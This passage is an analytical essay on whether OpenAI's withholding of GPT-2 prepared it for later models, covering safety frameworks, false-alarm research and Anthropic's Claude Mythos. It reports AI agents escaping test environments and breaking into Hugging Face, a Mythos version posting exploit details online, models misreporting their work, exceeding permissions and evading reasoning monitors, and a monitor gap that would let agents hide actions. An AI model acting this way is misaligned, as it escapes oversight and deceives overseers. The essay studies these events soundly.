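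OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, supplied the criteria that the GPT-2 release lacked. It originally covered cybersecurity, autonomous operation, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and rated the risk in each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. In 2024, OpenAI said it would not deploy a model rated High or Critical unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs.

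In April 2025, OpenAI revised the rule in its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the new version, it may deploy a model rated High once it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and a model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development. This standard gives the company more discretion than the earlier "Medium" limit. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, although persuasive false text was the main danger it had practised for with GPT-2.

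The 2024 submission presents GPT-2, the API and the framework as successive stages in OpenAI's learning, but it doesn't identify anything in the framework that came from GPT-2. The framework came four years and several much stronger models after GPT-2, so OpenAI may have learned more from GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### The people who left

Solaiman's report lists its authors in descending order of contribution, and the first four have all left OpenAI. Irene Solaiman later worked at Hugging Face. Miles Brundage left in 2024. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell went to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written GPT-2's technical paper.

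These departures weaken the claim that OpenAI practised for later models, since the people with the most practice had left before those models arrived. Whether they also weaken the general case for rehearsal depends on whose preparation counts. The standard is about organizations, and people who move to a competitor can still use their experience to prevent a bad decision there.

Anthropic is the obvious place to look for that benefit. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to specified levels of danger, about three months before OpenAI published its framework. GPT-2 plausibly had some influence on the policy, since some people worked on both companies' models. But we can't tell how much from that overlap, because Anthropic's founders had also worked on GPT-3 and thought for years about much more dangerous systems.

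### Safeguards switched on early in 2025

In 2025, companies twice took precautions before anyone had shown that their models were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's staged release in 2019. Unlike OpenAI, they released the models anyway, with extra safeguards switched on.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not rule it out for Opus 4, though it had not established that Opus 4 could provide such help.

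Anthropic gave uncertainty as its main reason, but it also gave rehearsal as one, explaining beforehand that early activation would let it learn from experience, improve its defences and reduce the inconvenience to users. It could check the results soon afterwards, for example by counting the harmless requests that the new filters blocked.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and carry out tasks. It treated the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called this a precaution and did not give practice as the reason, though it had described GPT-2 as practice four months earlier.

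OpenAI did use its experience with biology, however, when it faced a possible Critical model in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited the biology precautions OpenAI had outlined in June 2025 and said the company was "applying the same principle here". The post traced this approach to the 2023 framework and did not mention GPT-2. The biology precautions are therefore better documented than GPT-2 as preparation for 2026. They were also much more recent and used the same written thresholds.

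In February 2026, OpenAI launched the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company reports strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch since. This is closer to how hospitals practise, running repeated exercises and fixing the problems found in each before the next.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which use software tools on their own to pursue a task. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. At least one of the models involved was unreleased, so delaying its release could not have prevented the break-in.

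OpenAI had safeguards on its released products but had not applied them to its own experiments. The company reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, those safeguards would have prevented the incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring had concentrated on the internal uses and training runs it thought riskiest, and did not cover all the runs in which models used tools.

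GPT-2 gave OpenAI no practice at handling a model that could break into other companies. It could only write text, and all three tiers of potential misusers in OpenAI's analysis were people. It would be unfair to blame staff in 2019 for not planning for such a model. Still, the incident shows how a rehearsal can direct attention to the danger it simulates. OpenAI had practised asking who might misuse a model after release, but in 2026 it also needed to ask what the model itself might do before release.

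After the incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks on the models it intended to release and tightened its controls. Automated monitors now watch models for unauthorized activity and alert staff to the most serious cases. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. These procedures are much more definite than any that came from GPT-2, but OpenAI adopted them in response to the incident.

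OpenAI also had to tell outsiders what its agents had done, and by late October 2026 it had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The need for such notices was foreseeable in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues noted that nobody had settled how developers should notify the people affected by misuse. It was not foreseeable then that a developer's own agents would be responsible.

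A second failure followed within about two months. In September a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. Skryabina and colleagues observe that hospitals often identify the same lessons after successive exercises or disasters, which suggests that they haven't acted on them. OpenAI had certainly acted after July, and had given up a lot to do so, but it had not yet fixed enough.

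### Releasing Astra, then stopping its successor

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra was a more direct test of its release procedures. On 6 August, staff concluded they could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical rating, which means the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

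OpenAI released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with plans to widen access for defenders later. OpenAI had also limited access to GPT-2, sharing the larger versions with four partners, but with Astra it restricted access by use as well as by user.

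The safeguards had improved but were still imperfect. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still worked against the model itself, before other filters were applied. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra did so in none.

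Less than four weeks passed between OpenAI's warning and the release. Good procedures could explain that speed, as with the Swiss pharmacies that assembled their teams faster the second time, but so could commercial pressure. The procedures themselves also needed repair, which suggests that OpenAI was not well prepared. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, while the first Critical model was awaiting release.

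OpenAI's decision to shelve its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is stronger evidence that its criteria could stop a launch. It shelved the model on 28 September, having planned to release it in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests Astra did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to do more than it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

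That decision was a large commercial sacrifice by the standards of 2019. OpenAI was about to hold its annual developer conference and was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers. The company used decision criteria as intended when it tested for a fault, found it and gave up a planned launch.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should write structured safety documents before continuing any large training run for the most advanced models. A safety case is an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI called full safety cases for AI a goal. The proposal comes closer than the staged release did to meeting the 2019 recommendation to build decision frameworks, but OpenAI wrote it after two containment failures.

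OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after shelving its predecessor and days before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

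This is worryingly similar to one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so OpenAI may have fixed the worst of the problem. In some tests, the new model was also better than GPT-6 at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, which OpenAI relies on to catch unauthorized behaviour. Outsiders can see that a criterion stopped one release, but they can't easily tell whether the next model met it or whether OpenAI accepted a somewhat worse result on part of it.

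### Does practice on a weak model transfer?

A sceptic can reasonably doubt that GPT-2 had much to do with any of this. OpenAI lost little by waiting in 2019. Its first product, the GPT-3 API, was released the following year, so withholding GPT-2 disappointed researchers but no paying customers. The model was also too weak to do much damage if the company made the wrong decision. People who practise under such easy conditions may learn the procedures without learning to resist pressure. This fits the answers from the Manchester responders, who found the real-time exercise much more useful than the discussion.

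The objection applies more to some skills than to others. Staff can learn to write contracts, limit access or test for bias on a model that isn't dangerous, and the difference between providing access through an interface and providing a copy is the same for GPT-2 as for Astra. These skills probably did transfer, at least to GPT-3. But OpenAI could not practise being willing to lose money in 2019, because it had so little to lose.

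The shelving of GPT-6.1 doesn't settle whether the staged release of GPT-2 prepared OpenAI to hold back later models. OpenAI did give up a launch under pressure, but it was also under scrutiny for two recent failures, and a model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Either reason could have stopped the release at a company with no experience of GPT-2. Anthropic, which didn't run that staged release, has made a comparable decision. It told Axios that it had delayed a stage of training to improve security, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

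In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. If governments should make such decisions, the GPT-2 release in 2019 gave practice to the wrong people, because OpenAI consulted outsiders and testified to Congress but then decided alone. The Manchester exercises, by contrast, brought together the ambulance service, the hospitals and the regional commanders who would later have to carry out the plan.

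In 2019, the four GPT-2 partners studied the model, but nobody had the job of checking OpenAI itself. The company has since let outsiders look for faults in its internal systems. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, reported that a pilot review had found several weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this.

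On the available evidence, GPT-2 helped prepare OpenAI to control access to GPT-3 and gave it an early list of problems, several of which OpenAI left unsolved for years. The staged release is hard to credit with much of what OpenAI did in 2026. The precautions of 2025 are a more plausible influence, and the company probably learned more from the incident of July 2026 than from either. A better rehearsal for the next model would use a current system, put a real launch date at risk and involve whoever has the authority to stop the release. Like the pharmacies, the company could then repeat the rehearsal four months later and count how many of the expected actions people completed.

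## What a warning costs when no harm follows

Withholding GPT-2 probably prevented little misuse, so anyone who defends the decision as an example to others, or as practice, has to weigh its drawbacks. People with harmless plans for the model had to wait for it. OpenAI also warned of a danger that did not appear, which may have made later warnings harder to believe. At least one senior employee thought the decision was partly symbolic, which raises the question of whether the company was honest with the public.

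### Who had to wait

People outside OpenAI's four partner universities waited three months for the medium version of GPT-2, six for the large one and nine for the full model. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it predicted that such models would lead to writing assistants, more capable chatbots, and better translation and speech recognition. Anyone else who wanted to try the full model for these purposes had to wait or build a copy.

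The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* what it would cost to reproduce the model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. He estimated that renting 80 graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and train for ten months, but OpenAI published the original before ten months had passed.

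Howard concluded that small organizations would go without the model. He most feared misuse by foreign governments running disinformation campaigns, and they could easily find $100,000. By his account, the delay mainly hindered small organizations rather than those governments, although it may also have stopped some spammers. He also worried that a model few people could run would remain "abstract and mysterious" to everyone else, leaving them less able to judge the risk or build defences.

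Howard still didn't conclude that OpenAI should have published, and he ended by saying that he didn't know what it should do. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before releasing the details, and Howard didn't want AI researchers to adopt a laxer norm.

Nobody has counted the projects that the delay held up. The loss was probably small because GPT-2 wasn't good enough at most tasks to be very useful, and from August the public had a version nearly as good as the full one. The harm avoided was small for much the same reason. But a model that is more useful to fraudsters is usually more useful to doctors and programmers too, so a nine-month delay could hold up much more useful work with a current system than it did in 2019.

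### What studies of false alarms have found

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, villagers answer several false alarms and then ignore a real one. Researchers have tested this idea on tornado warnings in the United States, about three quarters of which are false alarms. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the area and period it covers. An area's false-alarm ratio is the share of its warnings that are false.

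*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the difference between an average area and a fairly bad one, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. But the study didn't measure how people responded to warnings, so it can't show that people died because they had stopped heeding them.

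For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done in response to 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010. Each interview took place within about a month of the event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimate that a ratio ten percentage points higher is associated with about 18% lower odds of acting.

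Most of these people had hardly noticed the false alarms. About 65% rated how common they were at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, although in most of the areas more than half the warnings were false. People seem unlikely to lose faith in warnings because of errors they haven't noticed, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Only 11% of the sample responded, and the researchers urge caution about the findings.

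A larger study found no such effect. For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States online in 2016 and used their postal codes to find the actual false-alarm ratio in each county. That ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action after a warning. People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to do so. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44.3% agreed that they would be more critical of later warnings, but 57.9% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions.

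About 30% of the respondents in this study lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, so there was less variation in which to detect an effect. Laboratory evidence is also inconclusive. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms made drivers less likely to heed a collision warning, and others in which drivers complied about equally regardless of the false alarm rate. False alarms probably reduce people's response to warnings in some conditions, but nobody can yet say by how much or how it happens.

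### How far this applies to AI developers

Tornado researchers study people who receive many warnings, most of them false. AI developers have issued only a handful of prominent warnings, too few to calculate a meaningful false-alarm ratio. None of these studies measures how much damage a single famous false alarm does, which is the relevant question for AI.

The people who hear the warnings also differ. A household deciding whether to go down to the basement has a few minutes and probably won't look up the county's record. Officials, journalists and rival researchers have weeks to decide how seriously to take a developer, and they can easily find out what that developer said in 2019.

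The Weather Service also gains nothing from a tornado scare, but an AI company that calls its model dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Trainor and colleagues found that people with more trust in their local weather forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the official record. If trust makes people more forgiving of false alarms, the public will probably be less forgiving of a company it already suspects of advertising.

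People's feelings after a false alarm suggest the same. Lim and colleagues found that when a tornado people had been warned about did not arrive, they felt much more relief and gratitude, and no more anger. These people had been spared something, but researchers who could not get GPT-2 had not been afraid of it, so when nothing happened they had only the inconvenience to remember.

One finding probably does carry over to AI. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41.1% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, while 35.2% described a warning given without good reason, and a few of this second group mentioned lies. Much of the public evidently cares whether a warning had good grounds. A developer can therefore protect some of its credibility by publishing its evidence when it gives the warning.

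### The charge of hype

Critics immediately accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Howard reported on 15 February 2019 that academics who worked on language had reacted mostly with hostility, and that many saw no reason to withhold the model except to generate media hype. OpenAI had made this easier to believe by giving selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration version while withholding the model itself (Fortune, 2025). Fortune also reports that one AI publication wrote an open letter urging the model's release.

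Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies' claims, made the same accusation seven years later. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), he cited GPT-2 as a reason to dismiss Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos, a model that the company had at first restricted and then released more widely with added safeguards. He pointed out that some of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had moved to Anthropic. He summed up their method as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat," and noted that the company's valuation had jumped after the warning.

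The pattern Marcus describes is consistent with both a stunt and a precaution. Staged release is supposed to end in release, and an honest developer who warns of a danger will also get press coverage. Better evidence would be whether the company used the delay to test the model and build safeguards, and how much money it gave up by waiting.

Marcus's article is better evidence that the GPT-2 episode still makes later warnings less credible, because he is a well-known critic and used the episode to argue against a warning about Mythos, a much stronger model. But the article doesn't show how many readers he persuaded, and he might have dismissed the Mythos warning even if GPT-2 had never existed.

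OpenAI's defenders can reply that it never gave the warning people remember. Its 2019 announcement was hedged, and in it OpenAI admitted doubt about whether withholding the model was right. Howard quoted that admission the next day. Headline writers reduced the announcement to a model "too dangerous to release", and the phrase stuck. Marcus refers to OpenAI's "GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post", although the post's title was *Better language models and their implications*.

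This is a fair defence of the text, but a weaker one of the publicity. A company that demonstrates a model it is withholding to journalists should expect headlines to leave out its doubts. Stating those doubts first makes this less likely. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, notes evidence that forecasters who are open about uncertainty can keep their credibility even when their forecasts are imperfect. It suggests presenting an alert as a sign of increased risk, because people lose faith fastest in alerts that sound like yes-or-no predictions and keep failing.

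### A drill or an alarm?

A developer may withhold a model to stop misuse or purely for practice, as in a fire drill. People who know that an evacuation is a drill don't conclude that the building is burning. But outsiders can't tell the reason just from seeing that a model is withheld, so they depend on the developer to tell them.

Suppose OpenAI would have withheld GPT-2 to set a precedent even if it had been certain that nobody would misuse it. The public could then have learned nothing from the decision about how dangerous the model was. But people would have taken it as a sign of danger, especially if the company talked mostly about spam and fake news, and so would have been misled even if every sentence in the announcement was true.

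Some experimental evidence suggests that people read precautions as a sign of danger. *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* reports two experiments on measures to protect people from electromagnetic fields. In the first, people felt more threatened when the authorities were taking precautions than when they weren't. The second found a difference in the same direction that may have been due to chance, and people in the precaution group had less trust in the protection of public health. If this holds for AI, a developer that withholds a model implies that it is dangerous even without saying so, so if the withholding is only a drill, the developer has to say that clearly.

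OpenAI's own fault was smaller. It gave both reasons from the start but never said how much each mattered, so the public could not tell whether it would have withheld a model it believed was harmless.

Earlier cases suggest that people will pay attention to a drill, though a developer might fear otherwise. Most of the staff surveyed about Manchester's Exercise Socrates found it useful even though they knew it was practice, and an argument about norms persuaded Connor Leahy not to publish his replica of GPT-2.

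Candour may also make the next request easier. During the coronavirus pandemic, health officials asked some people to isolate even though they might not have been infected. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* argues that officials should tell these people about that uncertainty, both to respect their autonomy and because officials might need to ask them to isolate again.

In February 2019 OpenAI could have written something like this (the wording and numbers are invented): "We think GPT-2 might help spammers, but we haven't tested this, and we put the chance of serious misuse at about one in ten. That justifies a delay of three months, or less if someone else publishes a similar model. We will then wait another six months to show other laboratories how a staged release works, and we would do this even if we thought the model harmless. We will use the time to try out a contract for sharing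 models and report what went wrong."

Critics could then have argued, as they should have, that six extra months was too long to spend on a demonstration. Anthropic came fairly close to this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when it gave uncertainty and practice as separate reasons for its extra safeguards.

### Clark's second thoughts

The most detailed criticism of the GPT-2 warning by someone who helped issue it is Clark's retrospective of June 2024. He found that all the misuses OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. They also seemed to him less significant than he had expected. OpenAI had not listed what he considered probably the most disruptive use, churning out poor-quality text to make money online.

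Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong partly by imagining what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model. Very few organizations have that much skill and money. Most misuse came only after somebody built an interface simple enough for lazy or unskilled people. He also admits that OpenAI did too few experiments to support its claims. For example, it compared synthetic news with real news but did not test whether GPT-2 could help anyone impersonate another person.

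He also suspects that the caution backfired. He thinks several groups built models like GPT-2 because OpenAI had broken a norm and they wanted to prove it wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model. This explanation fits the Brown University students better than Salesforce, whose model had features of its own. Fewer copies would not have meant less misuse, because the original would have been available from the first day.

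Falling training costs made lasting control hopeless in any case. Clark guessed that training GPT-2 had cost about $50,000 in 2019 and would cost about $250 in 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since estimated that the cost fell 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 to $73 (Willison, 2026). At that rate, about 2.5 times a year, the cost halves in roughly nine months, the length of OpenAI's delay. This is a strong argument against expecting to keep any particular model out of circulation for years, but a delay of a few months may still be useful if defenders have something to do in that time.

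Clark argues that people who understand a technology may correctly foresee how others will misuse it, but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He now prefers a few measures that would be good in any future to relying on "a very confident risk model". He has come to disagree with several popular proposals, including licences for developing AI, obstacles to releasing large open models and a worldwide halt to development. His main worry is that governments rarely give back powers they have acquired. He still supports a recommendation from the GPT-2 announcement that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

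By then Clark had helped found a company that such rules would restrict, which is a reason to treat his views on licensing with some care. But he gained little by admitting that his forecast had been off. He still conceded at the end that "significant regulatory actions" might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected, and that he wasn't sure anyone had properly assessed their downsides.

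Soon afterwards, in *Import AI 377*, Clark praised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for saying bluntly that it wanted to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, one of the ideas he had just criticized. He evidently thought it better to state a drastic aim openly than to leave people guessing. The same reasoning applies to a developer that withholds a model.

### Too early or too late

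Clark's lesson conflicts with Mowshowitz's argument in thezvi that developers who refuse to act "too early" against an exponentially growing danger will act too late. Suppose, for example, that a kind of AI fraud doubles every four months and a safeguard against it takes a year to build. If a company starts work when there are 10 cases a month, there will be 80 a month by the time the safeguard is ready. To have it ready at 10 cases a month, the company has to start when there are between one and two, and at that point most people will think it is overreacting.

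But the company has to know the growth rate. If the fraud actually doubles every two years, a company that starts at the same point will finish its safeguard about five years before there are 10 cases a month. This is roughly the mistake Clark describes. The two men disagree less than it seems, because good timing will look premature, as Mowshowitz says, and people who act early often have little idea how early they are, as Clark says.

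Neither argument shows whether a false alarm or a missed warning is worse. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by warning either more or less readily. For volcanoes, missing an eruption looks worse than a false alarm, since a miss can destroy trust in an institution for years. Nobody has comparable figures for AI.

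When the timing is this uncertain, the downside of acting early matters a great deal, and it varies with the measure. A company can write a release procedure or monitor misuse years before it needs to, with little burden on anyone else. Withholding a useful model burdens other people more, and a developer can't repeat public warnings of danger many times without being doubted. Mowshowitz would add that releasing everything as soon as it is ready also sets a precedent, since other developers get used to doing the same. A developer that wants to set a better precedent needs publicity, but it can publicize its procedure and limit its claims about danger to what it has tested.

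## Weighing the three standards together: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 probably prevented little misuse, influenced some other developers for a while and gave the company useful practice at restricting access. It also delayed other people's work and gave critics a false alarm to cite. A fixed procedure for combining these results makes it easier to see where people disagree. It is also worth trying on a case with better evidence of danger, such as Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

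### A procedure for an overall judgment

Start by listing the aims the developer stated before anyone knew the outcome, since only those earn credit for foresight.

Then ask whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and keep the answer apart from what the decision achieved.

An evaluator can next score harm avoided, norms established and organizations prepared separately, comparing each with what would have happened without the caution. Rough grades such as "small" and "large" are enough, since nobody has the data for anything finer. The evaluator can then subtract the downsides, which are delays to useful work, burdens on third parties, and any loss of trust in later warnings.

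Finally, each benefit should be counted only once. Suppose another laboratory copies OpenAI's contract for sharing unreleased models, and the contract later prevents a dangerous leak. The copying is evidence of a norm and also leaves that laboratory better prepared, so preventing the leak can count under norms or preparation, but not both. If defenders repair software during a delay, the repair belongs under harm avoided, and only a lasting improvement in how they make repairs belongs under preparation.

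### When practice pays for itself

If a cautious release prevents no harm at the time, its defenders have to justify it by its effect on later decisions. A break-even calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large that effect must be.

Suppose caution now costs 1 unit. A much more dangerous model may come along later, and mishandling its release would cost 1,000 units. The chance that such a release arises at all is 20%. If practice lowers the chance of mishandling it by *d*, then:

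*expected saving = 0.20 × d × 1,000 = 200 × d*

The saving exceeds the cost of 1 unit when *d* is more than 0.005, or half a percentage point. For example, if the organization would otherwise mishandle the release 30% of the time, practice only has to bring this below 29.5%.

But *d* has to be a net figure, because a false alarm can also make a later mistake more likely. Here are three possibilities in which practice helps by the same amount each time:

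| Practice lowers the chance of mishandling by | Lost credibility raises it by | Net reduction | Expected saving | Result after the cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points | 3 units | 2 units gained |
| 2 points | 1.8 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 units | 0.6 units lost |
| 2 points | 3 points | −1 point | −2 units | 3 units lost |

Early caution needs so little net benefit to be worthwhile that it probably is if practice helps more than lost credibility hurts. If practice helps less, caution does harm beyond its direct burdens. Nobody has measured this net effect for AI. Research on hospital exercises covers the benefits of practice, and research on tornado warnings covers the loss of credibility, but both come from other fields and have mixed results.

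A defender of caution can also lower the bar at will by assuming a bigger disaster. If the loss is 1,000,000 units instead of 1,000, practice is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of mishandling by one in 200,000. Almost any precaution would pass that test. But under the same assumption, a net increase of one in 200,000 in that chance would be enough to reject the precaution. Assuming a bigger disaster therefore can't replace evidence about whether practice helps.

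Comparing a precaution with another precaution is a more demanding test than comparing it with doing nothing. Suppose an internal exercise costs 0.1 units and lowers the chance of mishandling by 1 point, while withholding a model costs 1 unit and lowers it by 1.2 points. With the original loss of 1,000, the extra 0.2 points from withholding are worth 0.4 units but cost an extra 0.9, so the company should run the exercise and publish the model.

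The calculation can also cover norms if "mishandling" includes releases by any developer. A procedure that other laboratories copy then lowers the same number, so its benefit is less likely to be counted twice.

### What Anthropic withheld

In March 2026, a data leak revealed that Anthropic had a new and more powerful model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on 7 April and said the company did not plan to make it generally available. The programme of the same name gave restricted access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

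OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of its main models anyway, so it withheld the ability to run Claude Mythos Preview. A general release would have been easier to reverse than publishing weights, though Anthropic could not have recalled any attack code users had already obtained.

Anthropic's stated aims fit all three rationales. On harm prevention, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview's skill at building complete attacks was one of the company's main reasons for avoiding a general release. On norms, Anthropic invited other developers to help set industry standards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, added that the company wanted to push institutions towards "operating norms" suited to cheap AI models that are good at hacking. These norms are mainly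 for people who defend software, whereas OpenAI had wanted norms for people who publish models.

Anthropic also planned to rehearse by trying new safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which posed less risk, before using them to release models as capable as Mythos. Because it announced this plan in April, it can claim credit for it in a way that OpenAI can't claim credit for practising for a sudden AGI.

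### The evidence of danger

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. AI models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious ones before Anthropic released it to the public in February. Opus 4.6 was much worse at writing exploits.

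In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers describe testing Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Their lack of training matters because most misuse of earlier models came only after unskilled people could use them.

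Among the flaws Claude Mythos Preview found was one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which parts have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported range made sense but didn't check the start. Anyone who could connect to the machine could therefore report a start about two billion places away, too far for OpenBSD's arithmetic to handle. OpenBSD would then treat the same number as both below the gap and above everything received so far. It would delete the only gap on its list, try to attach a new one to it, and crash. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

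Outsiders could check little of this in April. Software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later which reports it already had. It also said that experts had given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports.

A larger sample gave a less favorable result. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report with the same title as the announcement, reviewers had by 22 May checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The model had given that rating to 6,202 flaws. At the same rate, nearly 3,900 of them would be serious, so Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws is reasonably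 well supported.

The best independent evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

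The simulated network had no staff defending it and the model was not penalized for triggering security alerts, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. But many real targets are badly defended. OpenAI had no comparable evidence about GPT-2 in February 2019, when it relied mostly on samples that alarmed its own staff.

Some of the danger came from the model itself. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes an early version that escaped from a sealed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites. Withholding a model from customers does not prevent such an escape. In November, Anthropic reported that a later version was less inclined to escape in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

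### What defenders did with nine weeks

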